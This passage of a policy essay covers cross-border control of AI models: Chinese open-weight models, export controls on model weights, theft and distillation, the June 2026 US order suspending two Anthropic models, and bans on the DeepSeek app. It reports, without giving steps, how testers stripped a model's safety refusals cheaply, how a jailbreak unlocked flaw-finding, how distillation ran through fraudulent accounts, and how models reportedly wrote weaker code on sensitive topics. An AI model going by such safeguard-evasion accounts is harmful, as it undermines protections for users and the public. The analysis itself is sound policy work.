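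A model's behaviour is harder to check than its origin. The chairs cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. A company might use such a model for months before anyone made a request that mentioned one of those topics.

The chairs also warn about hacking. In September 2026 an American developer assessed the newest open model from Zhipu, a Chinese company on a US trade blacklist, as comparable to Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu's model originally refused about 95% of harmful requests, but testers reduced the refusal rate to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. The chairs also cite public reports that an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several large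 South Korean banks in the autumn.

This is probably the most serious risk, but it has little to do with the three companies, since removing Qwen from Airbnb's customer service would not have protected a bank in Seoul.

The chairs made 12 recommendations, including that the United States develop more open models, with access to federal computing resources and government agencies as customers. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) also lists an "AI bill of materials" that would show buyers which models a product contains, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Under the main recommendations, most private companies could keep using Chinese models.

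### What a state can reach after publication

A government can most easily control what it buys. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill described by MeriTalk, would bar federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies tied to the Chinese Communist Party without special approval. Contractors are harder to supervise because they may not know what is inside the software they use. The chairs want a bill of materials because a contractor who bought Cursor would have seen only an American product.

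The largest open models need expensive servers, so many businesses pay a host to run them. A government can also order hosts on its territory to stop running these models, and it can order a repository to take down the weights. These orders would inconvenience ordinary users, but anyone who already had a copy could post it elsewhere.

Large business users are identifiable, and they have lawyers and reputations to protect. The Trump administration has considered making them disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Officials hoped to discourage use without imposing restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. A disclosure rule would also depend on companies knowing where their models came from.

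The Commerce Department's blacklist is of limited use here because it mainly restricts what people may send to a listed company, not what they may download from it. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) relays an Axios report that the department considered adding several Chinese AI labs to the list, and describes this as a way to block American access to their technology. However, Zhipu was already on the list when it released the model that worried the chairs.

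No government can recall model weights once they are published. American officials cannot remove them from a student's computer or a server in Seoul, and would struggle to find them inside a product under another name. Chinese military procurement records in the House report include a project to run models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet, where even the developers could not switch off the copies.

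Governments can still control future releases because the developer has not yet published the weights, and the developer's own government has the most direct power to do so. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, thinks China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. If so, Beijing will have ended free downloads that Washington could not stop, and American companies will have to use older Chinese models, pay for new ones or switch to non-Chinese models.

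### How far behind open models are

A control on closed weights is useful only while no open model can do the same things. If a licence rule kept a new American model entirely out of China, but an equally capable open model appeared six months later, the rule would have denied China that capability for six months. The licence requirement under 4E091 would probably have lapsed at about the same time, because it exempted closed models that open ones had matched.

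Estimates from 2026 put the gap at about the same length. In April Mahmood told the House's China committee that Chinese AI was generally considered about seven months behind American AI. China leads in open-weight models, so seven months is also a rough estimate of the gap between open and closed models.

The gap varies by ability. The comparison between Zhipu's model and Mythos Preview implies a gap of about five months in hacking, and the House chairs warn that the United States can no longer count on a safe lead of six months in cybersecurity. The methods behind these figures differ too much to show a trend, but none suggests that a control on closed weights could preserve a lead of several years.

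Even a delay of a few months can be useful, because software companies can find and repair flaws before attackers get a model that finds them just as well. But this helps people only if the warning comes early enough and someone makes the repairs.

The gap to unreleased models is longer than the gap to released ones, because developers test models before release and may keep their best ones for their own use. A spy who stole an unreleased model's weights would gain the public gap plus however long the developer was holding the model back. The most valuable weights to protect are therefore those no customer has used yet, and an export licence does little to protect them because the developer isn't trying to export them.

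### Theft and distillation

Stealing a model mostly means copying a large file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can copy it in a little over two hours. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the servers to 10 megabits per second, copying it takes nine days, which gives the security team a much better chance of noticing. Limits like this protect weights more directly than a licence rule does.

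The best-known public cases of insider theft involve secrets other than model weights. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to benefit Chinese companies. Weights have also leaked without any known government involvement. In 2023 Meta gave selected researchers access to its first Llama model, and about a week later someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan.

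Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, doesn't require access to the other model's weights. A developer sends a strong model large numbers of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The new model won't learn everything the original can do, but its developer avoids much of the work of producing good training examples.

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in early 2025. A year later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect millions of answers from its Claude models. Bot Mutiny reports that in September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency concluded that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns and that their government probably knew.

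The evidence that these campaigns happened is much stronger than the evidence about how much they helped. The chairs think "much" of China's apparent progress rests on American models. Some of that progress certainly comes from Chinese engineering, and even Mahmood, who blames a state-backed campaign of theft, told Congress that Chinese companies have sometimes competed legitimately. If the chairs are right, stopping distillation would widen the gap and make closed weights worth protecting for longer.

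4E091 already addressed this problem. If more than a tenth of a new model's training used unpublished data from a single closed model, the developer had to add the operations used to train the closed model to the new model's total. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations on answers from a closed model that took 2 × 10²⁶ would have counted as at least 2.1 × 10²⁶, well over the threshold. But a developer could avoid the rule by publishing the new model's weights, as most leading Chinese developers did.

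Companies that sell access to a model must do most of the work of preventing distillation. They can check who their customers are, limit how many questions each may ask and look for accounts that behave alike. These measures also inconvenience honest customers, and a patient developer can evade them by spreading its questions over many accounts and countries. The chairs want the government to penalize companies caught distilling models.

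American data-labelling firms would be easier to regulate because they are few and the United States can order them to stop selling training data to Chinese labs. They earn about $500 million a year from these sales, according to an unconfirmed Forbes estimate cited in the House report. If the sales stopped, however, Chinese labs could hire people elsewhere.

### Should governments restrict open release?

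Supporters of restrictions emphasise that publication is permanent. If a closed model turns out to help people build cyberattacks, its developer can correct it, suspend the users or withdraw it. The developer of an open model can only publish a safer version and hope that people use it. Removing most of the safeguards from Zhipu's model cost $4,400, which suggests that training a model to refuse harmful requests gives little protection once the weights are public.

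In 2025, BIS decided that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now". Open weights let small research groups study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and let small companies build products that large developers neglect, such as translation tools. Governments can test the models themselves. Users also keep more control over their data. The House committees accept that running Chinese models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

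BIS made its decision partly because it believed open models were clearly weaker than closed ones. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it promised to reconsider if the risks grew. A gap of only a few months between open and closed models is a good reason to reconsider, especially for hacking. A developer could give software companies a few weeks with a new model before publishing the weights, which would burden legitimate users much less than a ban.

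Restrictions by the United States alone would probably achieve little. In the ranking the chairs used, the best American open model was tenth, behind six Chinese ones. If the United States stopped American developers from publishing, users who wanted open weights would download more Chinese models, which is the outcome the chairs fear. American developers could also argue in court that publishing weights is protected speech, a question the encryption cases did not settle.

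The chairs therefore want more open models from the United States. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill with a similar aim, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. More American open models would reduce dependence on China but do nothing about misuse, because criminals and the Chinese military can download an American model and strip out its safeguards just as easily.

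## The US order cutting foreign nationals off from two Anthropic models

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can switch the model off for everyone, which nobody can do with an open-weight model. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, a San Francisco company, to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so within hours it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans.

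### Eighteen days

Anthropic had released the models on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model but had different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and blocked most requests connected with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer limits and was available only to selected organisations, for finding and repairing flaws in software.

The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, quotes the letter's main sentence, which required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement took effect immediately, carried criminal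 and civil penalties, and applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

The government relaxed the order in two steps. The table shows who could use each model.

| From | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | Selected partners | The public |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | More than 100 approved US institutions | No customers |
| 1 July | Approved US organisations, with talks about adding others | The public |

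In the second letter, dated 26 June, Lutnick lifted the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations on an attached list. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he also exempted the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, and kept the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models.

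According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company would give officials earlier access to important new models and set aside computing power for government research. The company had also trained a new filter that blocked the hacking technique behind the dispute in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding requests more often.

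Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) objects that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane, a law firm, represented a company suing over the order, but its description of the letter seems fair.

### What the government feared

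Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters story published in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not give Anthropic the evidence for this.

The immediate cause seems to have been a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify software flaws. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem. A White House official called the controls "a last resort", according to a Politico report cited in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

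Concern about Chinese access may have been another reason for the order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had already used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

Anthropic thought the order was out of proportion to the jailbreak. It said the flaws Fable 5 had found were minor and that other public models could find them too. It later tested this and reported that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI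 models* also cites a source close to Anthropic, who said the company had never refused to fix anything. The source said that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

Administration officials told Fox Business that the jailbreak had unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities, but they published no technical evidence. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but it named the models it had tested, so other researchers could check its results. On the public record, Anthropic has the better case about the jailbreak, but outsiders can't judge the suspicion about Chinese access.

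A rule based on nationality doesn't address either fear very well. A jailbreak works for an American criminal as well as for a foreign one. If officials were worried about Chinese and Russian spies, they did not need to cut off Canadians. Cutting off people in friendly countries might keep spies from working through accounts there, but spies could still work through accounts in the United States.

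Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two ways to decide when a model needs controls. A government can control a model only if it lets an adversary do something new, or it can control any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. Anthropic's tests are a good response only to the first standard. Hoefer sees a serious case for the second, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, and proving that it is new may take too long.

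But the Cato Institute pointed out that a government controlling dangerous abilities wherever they occur should have restricted other companies' models too. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites reports that officials had no plans to do so.

### A letter to one company

The government normally changes export controls by publishing a rule that applies to everyone. Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public comment, and may be confidential. BIS had used such letters to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China, most recently in 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

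Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers Lutnick cited. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

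Both are awkward legal bases for the order. Section 4817 also describes a process of interagency consultation and public notice. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed it and, if not, why he thought he could skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). The military intelligence power is tied to a list of countries, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it to require a licence for all foreigners worldwide.

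Other developers also could not tell from the June letter whether their next models would need a licence, whereas they could compare their models with the threshold in the repealed control on weights.

### Is using a model an export?

When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, they send and receive text while the weights stay on a server. The order covers that exchange only if the EAR control the model as an item and answering the question counts as exporting or releasing it.

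Mayer Brown notes that BIS had long taken the opposite view of remote use, and that its three advisory opinions to that effect were still on its website in June 2026.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, nevertheless considers the government's authority plausible. His answer depends on what the government wants to control:

- **The weights.** These are the best fit, because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so this control would reach only the company's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.
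- **Dangerous answers.** The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Instructions for a cyberattack might qualify if the tools for carrying it out are controlled.
- **Any use at all.** Rozenshtein finds it far from clear that this is an export. The government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, so that only a complete ban would work.

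The argument about dangerous answers is the most promising of these for the government, because a user does receive the answer. However, it covers few of the things people ask. A Canadian who wants help with a spreadsheet, for example, receives nothing on any control list. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government has to rely on the filters being weak, and it published less about that than about any other point. Lutnick's letter also didn't identify which controlled items the models' answers would help someone develop or use.

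Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that ordinary use is probably not a release, because a user never sees the weights, the source code or the model's design. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that potential access to technology is not a release if it reveals nothing about the technology. The deemed export rule also leaves out compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from them.

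The government's likely reply is that a user can copy a model's abilities by distillation. The essay argues that this possibility shouldn't make a chat count as a release, since a compiled program doesn't count as one just because someone might reconstruct its source code.

That comparison works better for foreigners in the United States than for those abroad, because the exclusion of compiled programs applies to deemed exports, and sending a compiled program to another country can still be an export. Distillation is also a real risk, but it takes a great many questions, so it might justify a limit on heavy users but is a poor reason to forbid a single question.

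The essay seems less convincing when it suggests that Anthropic might have used the exclusion for published software, because so many people could use Fable 5. Its main point is that those people never received the model, and it is hard to see how Anthropic could have published a model it hadn't released to anyone.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless makes the broader case for the government, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a model capable of helping with cyberattacks is the kind of thing they exist to regulate. This is a good argument that the law ought to cover such models, but the Harvard essay is more convincing on how the existing text applies to use over a network. Rozenshtein is probably right that the existing text lets the government restrict access to the weights and to some answers.

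### Why Anthropic couldn't sort its users

An IP address doesn't reveal a user's nationality. Payment details are little better, because a card shows only which country's bank issued it, and a Brazilian student in Boston may well have an American card.

The legal test also requires more than a passport check. Albergotti describes the order as limiting the models to US citizens, but "foreign person" in the EAR does not include permanent residents. A provider would therefore need to see the immigration papers of anyone without an American passport. Lutnick's phrase "any destination worldwide", read literally, would also cover an American using Fable 5 on holiday in Paris, though Anthropic described the order as applying only to foreign nationals.

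Many users never open an account with Anthropic. Other companies build its models into their own products through a programming interface, so Anthropic sees the company's request but not the person behind it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns such companies that they too may have to find out whether foreign employees or contractors can reach a controlled model, including indirectly through internal tools and autonomous agents. For an agent, somebody would have to establish who had set it to work.

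Anthropic said that Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people. A nationality check that was right 99% of the time would misclassify a million of every hundred million people. Lutnick made no allowance for best efforts, which were all France had asked of Yahoo. Anthropic faced criminal penalties for mistakes and had no time to build a check, so it had little choice but to turn the models off for everyone.

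The government got Anthropic to comply quickly, with one letter from Lutnick, because the company's staff and offices were in the United States and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. By comparison, Brazil needed five weeks, a nationwide block and another company's money to get X to comply. However, the US order also cut off Americans who were allowed to use the models, and organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to repair their software. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI.

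The letter of 26 June avoided the problem by dropping nationality as the test. The government approved whole organisations, including their foreign employees, so nobody had to check those employees' passports. Anthropic could restore access by checking the names of about a hundred organisations.

### Blocking by location, identity or ownership

Developers were restricting access to their models long before the order. Anthropic does not allow people in China to use its products. In September 2025 it also barred companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in China or another country it does not serve, although US law did not require this. Amodei said in early 2026 that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue.

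The ownership rule resembles the headquarters test for chips and the suspended BIS rule that extended its blacklist to companies owned by blacklisted firms. According to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Expands End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates* (2025), the BIS rule combined the stakes of all blacklisted owners. It covered a firm if three blacklisted companies each held a fifth of it.

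The next table shows whom each kind of rule excludes when the provider knows the relevant facts.

| User | Geoblock on China | Ban on majority Chinese-owned companies | Order of 12 June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese citizen at home in Shanghai | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Delaware, with American staff | No | Yes | No |
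| French engineer on a work visa in California | No | No | Yes |
| Chinese citizen with permanent residence in California | No | No | No |

The June order excluded the French engineer, who was an unlikely threat, and let in the Delaware subsidiary, because the EAR treat a company incorporated in the United States as American. An ownership rule would exclude the subsidiary and let in the engineer. It is better suited to keeping a model from Chinese AI developers, because they are companies, and it affects far fewer people. It is also easier to apply, since large customers sign contracts and someone can look up their owners.

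In practice, providers often have the facts wrong. A VPN gets around a geoblock, and a shell company can hide an owner. Resale is even harder to stop, because the customer the provider checks may be genuine but pass on requests from people in China.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distillation through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, some of them through commercial services that resell access. It said one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so many of them may have looked like ordinary busy customers. Anthropic campaigns for tighter controls on China, so its account should be read with some care, but its figures include only the accounts it caught.

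An identity check would make it more expensive to open thousands of false accounts. Since 2025, OpenAI has required some business customers to verify their identity with a government-issued document before they can use certain models. But a document shows who opened an account, and someone else may be using it. A driving licence also doesn't establish citizenship. Asking everyone for a passport would put off many honest users, much as Cerf warned in the Yahoo case.

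### No ruling, and a less formal method

A lawsuit might have settled whether remote use is an export. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion had been building Fable 5 into its products and had developers in Canada. It argued that no export control category covered access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Legion dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

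Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that Anthropic lost a different case against the government in September 2026, when a divided appeals court held that the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its supply chain on national security grounds. That case concerned what the Pentagon may refuse to buy, so it is a poor guide to whether Commerce may stop other people from using a model. But it does suggest that judges would be reluctant to second-guess officials about the danger.

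The government has also obtained similar results by asking. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes this as part of a new system of government control over releases. The system is formally voluntary. President Trump's executive order of 2 June invited developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any mandatory licence. HSF Kramer doubts how voluntary the system is after what happened to Anthropic, which had shown officials its models beforehand and still received the letter.

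Congress could give the order a firmer basis by passing the Remote Access Security Act. Mayer Brown takes that bill as a sign that BIS lacks power over remote access today. The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced on 26 June, would not help because it deals with rented chips and lets cloud providers report suspected misuse voluntarily (IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026)).

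In its November rule on remote access to chips, BIS attached the licence requirement to the chips rather than to their rental. It could have built on the June letter and required a licence for the rental, because if using a model over a network is an export, using a chip over a network could be one too. The officials who drafted the rule may have doubted that the theory behind the June order would survive in court.

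## National bans on the DeepSeek app

The US government could stop Anthropic with a letter because Anthropic is in San Francisco. DeepSeek and its servers are in China, and the company has no office anywhere else, according to Italy's competition and consumer authority, the AGCM (2025). When its free chatbot app spread worldwide in January 2025, governments that objected could write to the company, but it had no local staff or property for them to threaten.

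Most of the objections were about privacy. DeepSeek stores its users' input on servers in China, where the authorities have broad powers to obtain data from companies.

### Italy's order and the website that stayed open

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, sent DeepSeek a list of questions on 28 January 2025. According to D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*, a complaint from the consumer group Altroconsumo prompted the questions. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to. It also said that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores and that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did not apply to it.

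The GDPR applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. The Garante found that DeepSeek was doing so, because its website still worked in Italy and registered users could log in. On 30 January, the Garante ordered the two Chinese companies that run the service to stop processing the data of people in Italy. *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) cites Article 58 of the GDPR, which lets regulators limit or ban processing, and warns of fines and criminal penalties. It also faults DeepSeek for not naming a representative in the EU.

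A chatbot can't answer a question without processing it, so DeepSeek would have had to turn Italian users away to obey the order in full. The app stayed out of the Italian stores, but DeepSeek still served people who had already downloaded it and anyone who opened the website.

The Garante then wrote to an association of internet providers, but it could not require them to block the site. Italian law allows such blocks against pirated football and illegal betting, but not for privacy breaches. Longo, in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, quotes the Garante's complaint that without this power "it becomes impossible to enforce our measures". Brazil's Supreme Court had that power when it blocked X. The chatbot was also free, so there were no Italian subscriptions to stop.

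### The settlement with Italy's consumer authority

The AGCM had more success with a smaller demand. In April 2025 it opened a case over whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough about hallucinations, the false or invented statements AI models sometimes produce. DeepSeek did not respond to the first notice, so the AGCM published it in June. By September the company had hired lawyers in Milan, attended a hearing and offered changes, which the AGCM made binding on 16 December.

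DeepSeek agreed to show a permanent warning in Italian and translate its terms of use, which would make Italy the first country with its own version of the site. In its *Formulario Impegni* (2025), DeepSeek also promised to train its staff in Italian consumer law. If it breaks these commitments, Italy's competition authority (AGCM) can fine it up to €10 million. According to the AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks*, the authority also obtained commitments from the French developer Mistral, so it was not singling out a Chinese company.

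The Garante had therefore forbidden DeepSeek to process Italians' data, while another Italian authority, the AGCM, was settling the wording of the warnings that Italians would see when DeepSeek processed it. On 10 December, more than ten months after the Garante's order, AGCM officials tested the chatbot by asking it in Italian how it was, and it answered.

DeepSeek will check whether a visitor's IP address is Italian to decide which terms of use to show. It could use the same check to refuse most Italian visitors. Yahoo's French advertisements similarly showed that Yahoo could locate many of its users in France.

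The longer warning was already on the Italian site in January 2026, according to The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026). DeepSeek had also promised to make its models hallucinate less, but Fang Liang of the consultancy Concordia AI told the newspaper this would be "harder to guarantee". The Garante's order seems to have remained in force, since Global Trade Alert's *Italy* still listed it in early 2026 without a revocation date.

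The Garante had hoped for help from Italy's communications regulator, AGCom, which has more tools against websites. AGCom considers DeepSeek a search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms. The AGCM disagrees, because DeepSeek searches the web only when the user presses a button, and often answers from what the model learned in training. If the AGCM is right, AGCom may have no more power over the chatbot than the Garante has.

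### South Korea's pause and the app's return

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission wrote to DeepSeek on 31 January 2025 and started testing the app. DeepSeek cooperated much more readily than it had in Italy. On 10 February it named a Seoul law firm as its local agent and admitted that it had neglected some South Korean rules. The commission found that user information was going to ByteDance and advised DeepSeek to suspend the service. The app left South Korean app stores on the evening of 15 February.

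The commission was investigating DeepSeek under the country's Personal Information Protection Act, but it recommended the suspension rather than ordering it. DeepSeek had already withdrawn its Italian app before the Garante ordered anything, although South Korean officials thought this was the first time it had suspended its service voluntarily, The Korea Times (2025) reported.

As in Italy, only new downloads stopped. Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information* quotes Nam Seok, who ran the investigation, as saying it was "not easy" to block people who already had the app or who used the website on a computer. He asked those users to be careful.

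The commission reported in April that the app had been sending the full text of users' prompts to Volcano, ByteDance's cloud business, without proper consent. The app also had no age check, no way for users to keep their prompts out of AI training, and no privacy policy in Korean. DeepSeek said it used Volcano to improve security and the user interface, and the commission replied that this did not require users' prompts. DeepSeek had already stopped sending prompts to Volcano, on 10 March according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data* or on 10 April according to The Express Tribune.

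If a company accepts the commission's recommended corrections within 10 days, South Korean law treats them as a formal order, and the company must report its progress within 60 days. The commission had also shown that it would punish foreign companies. In 2024 it fined the Chinese shopping site AliExpress 1.97 billion won (about $1.4 million) over transfers of customer data abroad, according to IAPP.

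The app returned on 28 April with a Korean privacy policy, and users could refuse to have their data used for AI training or transferred abroad. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that officials had not yet verified whether Volcano had deleted the prompts it already held. Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* lists the commission's case as concluded in November 2025.

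South Korea did not stop its users' data from going to China. The new policy names three recipients there and one in the United States. Users now know about the transfers and can object, which is an improvement but does little for someone who mainly fears the Chinese state.

### Berlin's notice to Apple and Google

On 6 May 2025, Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, asked DeepSeek to make its transfers of Germans' data to China lawful, end them or remove its app from the German app stores. Article 46 of the GDPR allows companies to send data to a country like China, whose protections the EU has not approved, only if they add adequate safeguards. Kamp concluded that DeepSeek had not shown that the data had equivalent protection in China. The company did not comply.

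Kamp then turned to the app stores, which are a chokepoint for phone apps because Apple and Google run the two largest. Article 16 of the DSA lets anyone report illegal content to a platform, which must consider the report and decide what to do. On 27 June the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google. A block obtained this way would be new, according to heise online's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores*, because regulators normally punish GDPR breaches with fines.

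A notice is much weaker than an order. A platform that ignores one can lose its protection from liability, but only if a careful company could see that the content was illegal without a detailed legal examination. Deciding whether Chinese law protects personal data as well as EU law does requires a very detailed one. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* warns that such notices turn Apple and Google into judges of complicated privacy disputes, and that an app could be "illegal" in one EU country and acceptable in another.

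Neither company seems to have announced a decision, so the app's legal position in Germany is unclear in 2026. Removing the app would not have affected the website or phones that already had it.

DeepSeek probably responded differently to each regulator because of what the regulator asked for, more than how well the regulator argued. DeepSeek translated a policy and added a few settings in weeks. But a company in China may be unable to protect Germans' data from the Chinese authorities, even if it wants to.

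### Bans on government devices

Governments have found it easier to ban DeepSeek from their own equipment. By February 2025, Taiwan, Australia and the US states of New York, North Carolina, Texas and Virginia had banned it on government devices, according to GZERO Media. On 19 October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to remove it. Kitson (2026) reports in *US federal agencies are no longer allowed to use DeepSeek* that the order covers both DeepSeek's own tools and other companies' applications built on its technology. Beijing accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security.

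A state can enforce a ban on DeepSeek within its own government because it owns the devices, runs the networks and employs the users. Its IT staff can delete the app and block the website, and managers can discipline anyone who gets around the block. The state doesn't need cooperation from anyone in China, or from Apple or Google.

The ban is also very narrow. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that it does not cover private computers or personal use. An official can still use DeepSeek on a personal phone, though the files that most need protecting are usually on the office computer.

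An IT department can search its machines for the DeepSeek app, but products built on DeepSeek's models are harder to find. A Chinese model inside a supplier's software can go unnoticed, as the one in Cursor did at first.

The department's reasons were data protection and the risk of malware, according to Woollacott (2026), in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*. The data protection concern applies much more to the app than to a copy of the model on an American server, which doesn't need to send anything to China.

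### Blocking an app and blocking a model

DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so people can also use them through a European or American cloud provider, which receives the prompts, or on their own machines, without sending the prompts to anyone. The table shows which measures cover each way of using the models and which risks remain.

| | DeepSeek's app and website | Copy on a European or American cloud | Copy on the user's own machine |
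| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italian order | Covered, but the website stayed open | Not covered | Not covered |
| South Korean suspension | New app downloads only | Not covered | Not covered |
| Berlin notice | App store listings only | Not covered | Not covered |
| US federal order | Covered on agency systems | Covered on agency systems, if anyone notices | Probably covered on agency systems |
| Data sent to China | Yes | Not normally | No |
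| Censored answers | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Who can stop misuse | DeepSeek | The host | Nobody, once the user has the file |

Privacy law still applies to a European host, but regulators can enforce it in the usual way because the host has an office and a bank account. For a user worried about data going to China, switching to such a host solves most of the problem the three regulators were trying to address.

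Running DeepSeek's model outside the company's own service removes only part of the censorship. The service filters some answers on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, and a copy run elsewhere avoids that filter. But the model was also trained to avoid these subjects, and every copy starts with that training. Unlike people who use the app, users who have the weights can try to train the avoidance out, as the American company Perplexity did with a version it published in 2025.

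App bans don't prevent serious misuse, because attackers have good reason to run a private copy of the model instead of using DeepSeek's own service, which can log requests and close accounts. South Korea's suspension of app downloads, for example, could not have prevented the reported use of a DeepSeek model in the 2026 attacks on its banks.

The AGCM's settlement is the only one of these measures that might change the model itself. The Italian warnings appear only on DeepSeek's own service, but if the company trains its next model to hallucinate less and publishes the weights, every copy of that model will hallucinate less too. The AGCM would find it hard to tell whether any improvement came from the settlement or would have happened anyway.

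### Symbolic bans and changed conduct

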